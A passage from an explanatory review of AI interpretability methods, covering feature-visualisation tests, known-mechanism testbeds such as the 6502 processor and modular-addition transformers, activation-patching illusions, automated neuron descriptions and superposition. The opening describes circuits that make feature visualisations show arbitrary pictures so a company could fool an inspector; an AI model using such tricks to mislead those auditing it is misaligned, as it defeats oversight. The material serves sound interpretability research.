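With copies of this circuit, they could shuffle the pictures for all the units in InceptionV1's final layer, or replace them with the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method, which needs no classifier, adds parts that switch on only when the activation is higher than any photograph makes it, as happens during visualisation. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly the same picture and left its accuracy unchanged.

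An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a trick, though a company could use one to get past an inspector who relied on these pictures. To look for a similar problem in an unaltered InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues compared each layer's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for the visualisation of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. The visualisations scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

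They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how a network processes natural images. This seems right about the route an image takes through the network, and anyone who used such a picture to work out which earlier units recognise cats could easily be misled. Their conclusion is weaker evidence against the claim that the picture shows what the final unit responds to, since a cartoon and a photograph can both make a person think of a cat even if she recognises them in different ways.

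### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper proves a more general limit. If a perfect program found the images with the highest and lowest activations and reported both values, we could always predict the unit's activation for another image by guessing the midpoint. We would never be wrong by more than half the range.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no method of prediction can guarantee an error smaller than half the range between a unit's lowest and highest activations. For any method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and activations for which the method is wrong by at least that much on some image. Nor can any method guarantee to tell us whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. Knowing that the activation never falls when an input rises doesn't help. Stronger assumptions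 do help, such as assuming that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input. If we know that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next, we can at least tell which extreme it is closer to.

A's h2 and its replacement from the start of the report, max(0, x1 + 2 × x2 − 2), could have identical pictures. For inputs between 0 and 1, both reach their highest value, 1, at (1, 1), and both are 0 at (0, 0). But on (1, 0.6) the original gives 0.6, which is closer to its maximum, while the replacement gives 0.2, which is closer to its minimum.

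The theorem is compatible with the 82% that people scored with visualisations in the first test. It concerns guarantees that hold for every possible unit and every image, while the participants saw units from real trained networks and photographs from the two ends of the range. They could also assume that a unit that responds to one striped surface will respond to others, which is often true, though no picture can guarantee it. Similarly, someone who had seen only (1, 1) and had to choose between (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.2) would be right for both versions of h2. The theorem gives more reason to worry about images between the extremes, where people's accuracy fell sharply in the 2023 experiment.

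The nine photographs that activate a unit most also show only the top of its activation range. Photographs did better in the tests, but that doesn't guarantee they will do well for another unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have shown people different kinds of pictures and asked them different questions. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of seeking the strongest activation. In the study, 58 people rated the pictures and described them in a few words. VITAL's pictures got much higher ratings than earlier ones, and the descriptions were closer to the correct class.

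Those tests measure whether people can recognise what a picture shows, not whether they can predict what the unit will do. For hidden units, participants rated how well the picture matched image patches that strongly activate the unit. VITAL makes its pictures using patches of that kind, so a high rating partly reflects how the pictures were made. The researchers mention that VITAL also did best in a multiple-choice test modelled on the earlier experiments. Even so, a picture made to resemble photographs needs to be compared with the photographs themselves.

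Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in tests where people choose between two photographs. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should give almost no information about it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the photograph that looked more like the weakly activating images. Some of the success in the older tests therefore came from knowing what a unit does not respond to. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 comparison, 83% to 80%, but subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

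In their new tests, participants saw how a network component responds to example images, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph or described in words what it detects. Neither test has a wrong photograph to rule out. The components came from sparse autoencoders and were not single units. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) had suggested a similar change to the older tests, from single neurons to combinations of them. The analysis of the new tests covered 377 people and six vision transformers. Two of these had learned from labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses.

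| Network | Type | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

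(The click score depends on how strongly the component responds at the chosen spot, so it is not a percentage of correct answers.)

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the older network of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though their clicks were worst and their descriptions agreed least for that network, so here too confidence was a poor guide to actual understanding. Components that respond to a small, definite area of the image were easier to understand than those that respond to large areas. A network's performance on standard tasks did not predict how well people understood it, though with only six networks, the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

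These results are more encouraging than those of the 2021 test, since people could often point to the right place in a photograph they had never seen. But they don't isolate the effect of feature visualisation. Every participant saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and heat maps of where the component responds, and the photographs and maps may account for most of the participants' success.

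### What a correct answer measures

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the share of people who choose the right image as a practical measure of how interpretable a neuron is. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, a person who chooses correctly understands something, because she has answered a new question about the neuron. But the questions in these experiments are only about what makes one unit or component respond, not what the network then does with the response.

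Someone could choose correctly between (1, 1) and (0, 0) for h2 every time without knowing that network A subtracts h2 from the total. She might reasonably think that h2 helps to raise the output at (1, 1) because it responds so strongly there, and she would then be wrong about what happens when it is removed. Harding sets three conditions for saying that a unit represents something, and these experiments test only one of them, whether the activation carries the information. To test the other two, experimenters would have to ask people what happens to the output when the unit is switched off or forced on.

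Low scores are also limited evidence, because participants had little time with each unit. In Fel's experiment, a session of about seven minutes covered all 57 questions. The experts in Borowski's study knew this kind of network but had no special knowledge of the units they saw. A researcher who spends weeks on one unit can create her own images, cover any part of them and immediately see whether her guess was right. None of these experiments let participants do that before testing them, so they measure what people learn from looking at a few pictures. Probing a unit might teach them much more.

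## Tests on machines whose workings are already known

In the experiments with pictures, researchers could check whether people predicted a unit's response, but not whether anyone had explained it correctly, because nobody knew the right explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing their methods on a machine that people already understand. They study it as if they knew nothing about it, then compare their findings with how it actually works. If a method gives the wrong explanation there, they have less reason to trust it on a brain or a large network. A success is weaker evidence, because the machine may have been unusually easy to explain.

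In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined his colleagues studying a radio in the style of molecular biology. They would get many identical radios, fire metal particles at them, and record which damaged parts went with which faults.

### A processor studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, connect. The resulting simulator reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

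Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviour. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the data cover only the first ten seconds of each.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers, and then reads the next instruction. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead them towards this description.

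| Analysis | What it showed | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring: grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as ones that store a value | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning: comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightnesses | The five examples they give have no direct role in setting brightness |
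| Joint activity: checking which transistors switch on together | Very weak links between most pairs, but strong coordination across 64 transistors | Similar statistics in brains need not mean similar workings |
| Regional activity: adding up the switching in one area | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Influence: testing whether one area's past helps predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, a store for results, but in Pitfall not the reverse | Each affects the other |
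| Summary: reducing all the activity to six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are correct, but even together they don't amount to the description that students learn.

Jonas and Kording also damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each of the three games could still draw its first frame. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the total of 3,510.) Forcing the transistors off instead might have given different numbers.

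Jonas and Kording call findings such as a "Donkey Kong transistor", one whose loss stops only that game, "grossly misleading". A game is a list of instructions in memory, and each transistor does a small job that any program might need. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a digit in addition, and of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong has to carry that digit before its first frame. Damage to the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong in the test, but it would also spoil any other program that carries that digit, and perhaps a later stage of Space Invaders. The full list of lesions correctly records what happens for each of the 10,530 pairs of transistor and game, but it can't be used to predict what would happen to a fourth game.

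Jonas and Kording suggest that simpler behaviours would have made the lesions more informative. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the transistors whose removal stopped it would have been related to that operation. Better theories would have helped too, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* says we don't know whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules, as a processor does. If it doesn't, a method's failure to find the processor's modules matters less. Even so, if damaging a part stops a behaviour, it doesn't follow that the part is for that behaviour. That inference can fail in any machine whose parts serve many purposes.

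The study also tested a first pass, not a long investigation. Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, and they judged for themselves how far the results fell short. Nobody unfamiliar with the chip tried to build on the results, for example by writing new programs to find out what the 186 transistors had in common. So the study is good evidence that a large collection of standard measurements isn't understanding, but weaker evidence about where patient probing could lead.

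### A network that adds like a clock

When researchers train a network on arithmetic, they know the rule behind the examples but not how the network applies it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of "ground truth", one about the data and one about the model. Researchers still have to work out the second, which is easiest when the network is tiny.

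Their favourite example is modular addition, which wraps round as the hours do. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. They concluded that it adds a and b in four steps:

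1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities taught in school, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct.
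4. It repeats this for several values of k, adds up the results and gives the answer with the highest total.

The last step matters because, with a single k, wrong answers can score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

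Nanda and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence for this account. The activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from the waves for a single k, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing the waves for any of the five values of k made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else from its output cut the loss by 70%.

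Nanda and colleagues could then explain a pattern that had puzzled people. The network gets its training examples right early on but fails on new pairs until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly succeeds. By tracking the five waves separately, they found that the general method had formed gradually, well before the jump, which came when training removed the memorised answers. Someone who watched only the accuracy on new pairs would probably have thought that the network found the method all at once. The explanation therefore let them answer questions they could not have answered by watching, although it did not let them predict when the jump would come.

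Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can use another method. They trained two networks on addition that wraps round at 59: a standard transformer and one with fixed attention. (Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes.) They called the new method the Pizza, and gave the name Clock to the one that Nanda and colleagues had described.

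An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The method uses the point halfway between two hours instead of adding their angles. The pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 7 and 6 add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the line identifies the answer. But 12 and 6 are opposite each other, as are 1 and 7, so both midpoints fall in the centre, although the sums are 6 and 8. The network resolves this ambiguity by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

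The two methods also differ in their outputs, because the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle in the Pizza but not in the Clock. When the network with fixed attention was restricted to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Two later papers revised this account. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks use versions of one general method, which resembles a theorem for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each hidden unit responds to a set of possible answers, and the correct answer is the one these sets have in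 common.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had studied and looked at all the hidden units with the same k together. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to these units formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

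Much of the original account still holds. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found the numbers arranged on a circle, and nobody disputes that the network relies on a few values of k. Step 2, how the network combines the two angles, is in doubt. The ablations confirmed which waves the network needs, but several ways of combining the angles need the same waves. Since the outputs of the two networks differ, part of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call this two methods or two versions of one method.

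*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended a generalised form of the trigonometric explanation to other operations, such as reordering a list, but this extension held up less well. According to McCracken and colleagues, another team later examined networks trained under the same conditions and found a different mechanism.

These researchers were specialists with complete access to some of the smallest transformers anyone studies. They learned much that was correct, but still took more than two years to find that an important step might be wrong.

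### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can build a network from a known program so that they have an answer to check against. A tool called Tracr converts a program written in a small language named RASP into the weights of a transformer, with no training. One such program computes, at each letter, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the letters a, x, x, b, it gives 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Anyone who can read the program knows that one part of the finished network marks each x and another averages the marks.

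Compiled weights look very unlike those of trained networks, so a method might work on them only because they are so tidy. InterpBench reduces this problem by training new networks to follow the same steps as the compiled ones. The training penalizes any effect on the result from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights are close to those of ordinary networks, but the correct explanation is still known.

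*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of these networks to test AI agents as investigators. The agents knew which parts formed each circuit and had to say what each part did, for 163 parts in total. They observed a part, proposed a role for it, wrote code to test the proposal by intervening, and tried again if the proposal failed.

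The best agent chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of the parts. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. Detailed descriptions were harder, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The agent that best described a network's whole task was right 83% of the time, but it had also seen example inputs and outputs, which may sometimes have revealed the task. The stronger agents usually based their first ideas on what they had observed. They went wrong more often when testing those ideas, because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty.

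This shows that the interventions can reveal what the parts of a small circuit do. No people took the test, so it doesn't show what a person would learn from the interventions. The agents also didn't have to find the circuits, which had only about two parts on average.

### When many explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues used small networks to count how many explanations pass the usual tests. Their XOR network has two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer can try every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's units could be described as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways on average that fitted the activations, or more than 45,000 ways in all.

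They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for groups of units that behaved like those gates when they swapped activations between runs. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different arrangements altogether.

One unit can fit two labels. For example, a unit that adds its inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four ordinary inputs. It is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 1. Describing it as an adder is better than either label, but a search limited to logic gates can't find that description. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from the kind of explanation that Méloux and colleagues allowed.

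The 85 circuits aren't all competing explanations either. A network may contain several parts that could each compute XOR alone, so showing that one circuit can do it doesn't show that the whole network relies on that circuit. This supports the conclusion that the usual tests are too weak, but not the stronger conclusion that no explanation is better than the others.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell as networks learned more logic gates at once, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

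Méloux and colleagues accept that having more than one explanation of a network may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control it. It matters to someone who wants to know why the network does what it does, unless the explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, in which case they may be equivalent. If their predictions differ for some intervention, a researcher can try it and rule out at least one explanation.

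### A patch that works by another route

Interventions can mislead too. In activation patching, a researcher saves an activation from one run of a network and inserts it into another run. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". She saves one part's activation from that run, then inserts it while the model completes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

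Information often lies in a combination of many units, so researchers also patch combinations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the output for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the activations are x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x, so only the third unit carries the input to the output.

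If we run this network on 1 and patch in the average of the first two units from a run on 5, the average rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so the patch adds 2 to both units. The activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This makes it look as if the first two units carry the number, even though the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0 in a normal run. The difference in the average comes entirely from the first unit, and the patch changes the output by adding that difference to the second.

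Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it unfinished sentences in which one of two named people hands something to the other, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. A combination of units seemed to record the order of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier researchers had found to contribute very little. The effect could also explain why people had managed to change a fact in a language model by editing layers that don't store it. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching, and they describe a combination in another part of GPT-2 that does carry the order of the names, which they confirmed with further experiments on how the network uses it.

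Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" but don't dispute the arithmetic. They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also object to the test for illusions, in which Makelov and colleagues keep only the part of a patch that can affect the output and call the patch illusory if that part works much less well than the whole patch.

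In the copying network, patching the third unit is clearly legitimate, but Wu and colleagues calculate that this test would bring the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading patch, so the legitimate one looks worse. Wu and colleagues mention that the original experiments also rescaled the remaining portion to full length. That step brings the output to 5 for both patches, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the result worse still. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the misleading patch in this network.

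Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patches in the suspect layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied mainly on how far the patch shifted the model's scores for the two names.

Wu and colleagues make a good case against the test, but the original warning still holds. A person who studied only the patch could correctly predict its effect but would be wrong about why the network copies its input in a normal run. She might expect the network to fail without the first two units, but if she removed them, the output would still be x.

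A related problem affects the usual way of scoring circuits. Researchers keep the circuit running, replace the signals from the rest of the network with zeros, averages or signals from another input, and measure how close the output stays to the original. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size in ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in ordinary language models. They tested whether the higher-scoring circuit also gave the full network's answers more often on new inputs.

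Often it didn't. Among circuits found by automatic search, the worse of the two had the higher score in the following share of pairs:

| Replacement signals | InterpBench networks | Ordinary language models |
|---|---|---|
| From another input | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Most of these mistakes reduce accuracy by only a point or two, but some reduce it far more. Geng and colleagues attribute them partly to the replacement signals, which put the circuit in conditions unlike those of a normal run. When they restored some of the original signals, the ranking became correct in 96 of 100 cases they had selected.

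Their own standard is imperfect because they also ran the circuits on replacement signals when judging which was better. Their results therefore mainly show that two reasonable tests can disagree. However, some altered circuits scored higher than the one known to be correct while matching fewer of the network's answers, which is hard to excuse.

### From small machines to large ones

A processor is in one way a harder test than a neural network. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their instructions in memory, not in the transistors that run them, so damaging the transistors could never have revealed much about either game. A trained network's abilities lie in its weights, so removing part of it may reveal more. In another way the processor is easier, because engineers divided it into separate modules with clear jobs, which nobody did for a network.

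Larger models could also make these problems either better or worse. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small transformer, and they expect larger models to need automated methods. Méloux and colleagues accept that their ambiguities might disappear in large language models, but say that someone would have to show why. They found less ambiguity when a network learned several tasks, which gives some reason for hope because a language model learns an enormous number of tasks. But Geng and colleagues found that the scores were misleading more often in ordinary language models than in purpose-built ones. Those two groups of models also differed in their tasks and circuits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realistic training.

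Khan and colleagues also tried their agents on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit for adding three numbers. The best agent described eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly, judged against an earlier analysis by people. Such analyses can be incomplete or wrong. For example, Geng and colleagues tested a published circuit for completing code documentation, and it gave the same answer as the full model only 34% of the time.

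## Predicting neurons in large language models from written descriptions

Large language models have too many neurons for people to examine each one by hand. Even GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a 2019 model, has 307,200, so researchers use other language models for much of the work. One model is given texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of what the neuron responds to. A second model, given only this description, predicts the neuron's activations on new text. If the predictions are good, the description must contain usable information about the neuron.

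### Describe, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this test at OpenAI. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 pieces of text and record the neuron's activation on every token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 pieces with the strongest activations and ask it for a short description.
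3. Give the description to GPT-4 again, now acting as the "simulator", and have it predict the activation on each token of a text.
4. Score the predictions by their correlation with the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose the text is "Flights to Denver and Boulder", and the real activations on its five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. The description is "the word Denver", so the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 0.97, even though the description leaves out Boulder. A high score mostly shows that the simulator got the strongest activations right.

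The researchers also had a stricter score, which checks whether the predictions could do the neuron's job. They replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the model runs, and measure how much the model's output changes. Then they do the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The score is

1 − (change with the predictions ÷ change with the average),

so perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the average score 0. This takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

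The results were poor. In one of GPT-2's layers, the average score was 0.147, even on a mixture of random texts and texts that activate the neuron strongly. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply in larger models. OpenAI's announcement of the same name reports that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were part of the problem, since people wrote better ones.

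OpenAI also pointed out that even a perfect description of when a neuron fires leaves out what its activation does. For example, "fires on full stops" could equally describe a neuron that makes the model begin the next word with a capital letter or one that counts sentences.

### An audit of the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each, they collected words and phrases that fitted the description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected texts on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered them.

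The neurons fired on 64% of the texts that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the texts on which the neurons fired. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A bad description can get a high score because the score came from only ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score.

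Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is". If it uses a neuron described as responding to years to produce the answer, replacing that neuron's activation with the one from a prompt about a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that GPT-2 used the neurons this way. The neurons may still contribute, since the year may be spread over so many of them that changing one makes little difference. When Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the described concepts from 16 neurons at once, it did nearly as well with randomly chosen neurons as with neurons whose descriptions matched.

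They also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for the purpose. Two readers could disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and so make different predictions from the same description.

### One neuron with three meanings

The texts chosen in the first step can mislead even a careful reader. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had shown this two years earlier with BERT, a language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that did so began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have felt fairly sure what the neuron detects.

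Neuron 221 was not unusual. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Two annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been picked at random or because they strongly activated a neuron or a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons). Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets picked at random. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

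Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, so its extreme sentences come from a different region of BERT's activation space. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences for any direction are often alike. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there, and one annotator found about three times as many patterns as another.

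They did find some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common in all four collections, so some of BERT's directions do have stable meanings. But a researcher can't reliably find them from the top ten sentences in one collection.

### More concepts than neurons

For several years, the leading explanation for why a neuron would respond to unrelated things was superposition. This is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

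Suppose a layer of four neurons must represent six concepts. Four neurons form six pairs, so each concept can have its own pair, and both neurons in the pair go to 1 when the concept is present. A unit in the next layer can detect the concept that uses neurons 1 and 2 by computing max(0, n1 + n2 − 1), the same formula as h2 in network A. If that concept is present, the result is 1. Any other concept on its own activates at most one of the two neurons, so the result is 0.

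Each neuron now helps represent three concepts that may be unrelated, which makes it polysemantic. The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If the concept on neurons 1 and 3 occurs with the one on neurons 2 and 4, all four neurons are at 1, and the next layer detects all six concepts.

If real networks work like this, describing single neurons is hopeless, and researchers have to recover the combinations first. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns a layer's activations, a, into a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild a from f. Training minimises

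(error in rebuilding a)² + λ × (sum of all the features),

where λ is a positive number that sets the importance of the second term. The features can't be negative, so that term pushes most of them to zero. For the layer above, a good autoencoder would find six features, one per pair. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used the method to break a real layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. A person who rated both without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

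The method has drawbacks. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that one public set of autoencoders, for two fairly small models, has tens of millions of features to describe. Autoencoders also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A researcher who studies the features is therefore studying an imperfect copy of the network, and has to show that her findings also hold for the original.

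### The cat and the car again

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had suggested having GPT-4 explain neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had taken a wrong turn. He says superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network in which he and others had found the most famous examples of superposition. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

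The best-known example was a neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share, according to an article in MIT Technology Review summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). If so, a plain V with no cat or car in the picture should also activate the neuron. The description "cats and cars" wouldn't lead us to expect this.

Another example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

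He also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no neurons that people could interpret. He blames this on faults in the network's design and on weak tools. He kept the size and training data the same but added later improvements that help deep networks learn, and he then found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He calls the retrained network "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, we would expect small networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron instead.

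In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first learns to detect one thing and then adds others, each related to the one before. One neuron started with the letters "iy", then added "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think it combined unrelated things.

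The explanation is good for that neuron because he could watch it develop. Applying it to neurons whose history nobody has followed is riskier. With a little imagination, people can connect almost any two things, and Bolukbasi's annotators agreed on a pattern in one out of seven random sets of sentences. One could check this by mixing the texts that activate two different neurons and seeing how often judges still find a connection.

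Cammarata's figures for language models are preliminary. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a "pole" and can have its own job. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By the most generous measure in the 2023 project, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

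### Goodfire's measurements

Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis. The technical study followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the neurons in such a model are grouped into "experts", and a small part called the router chooses a few experts for each token.

They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss were originally 2, this rise would lower a typical p from 13.5% to 12.8%.

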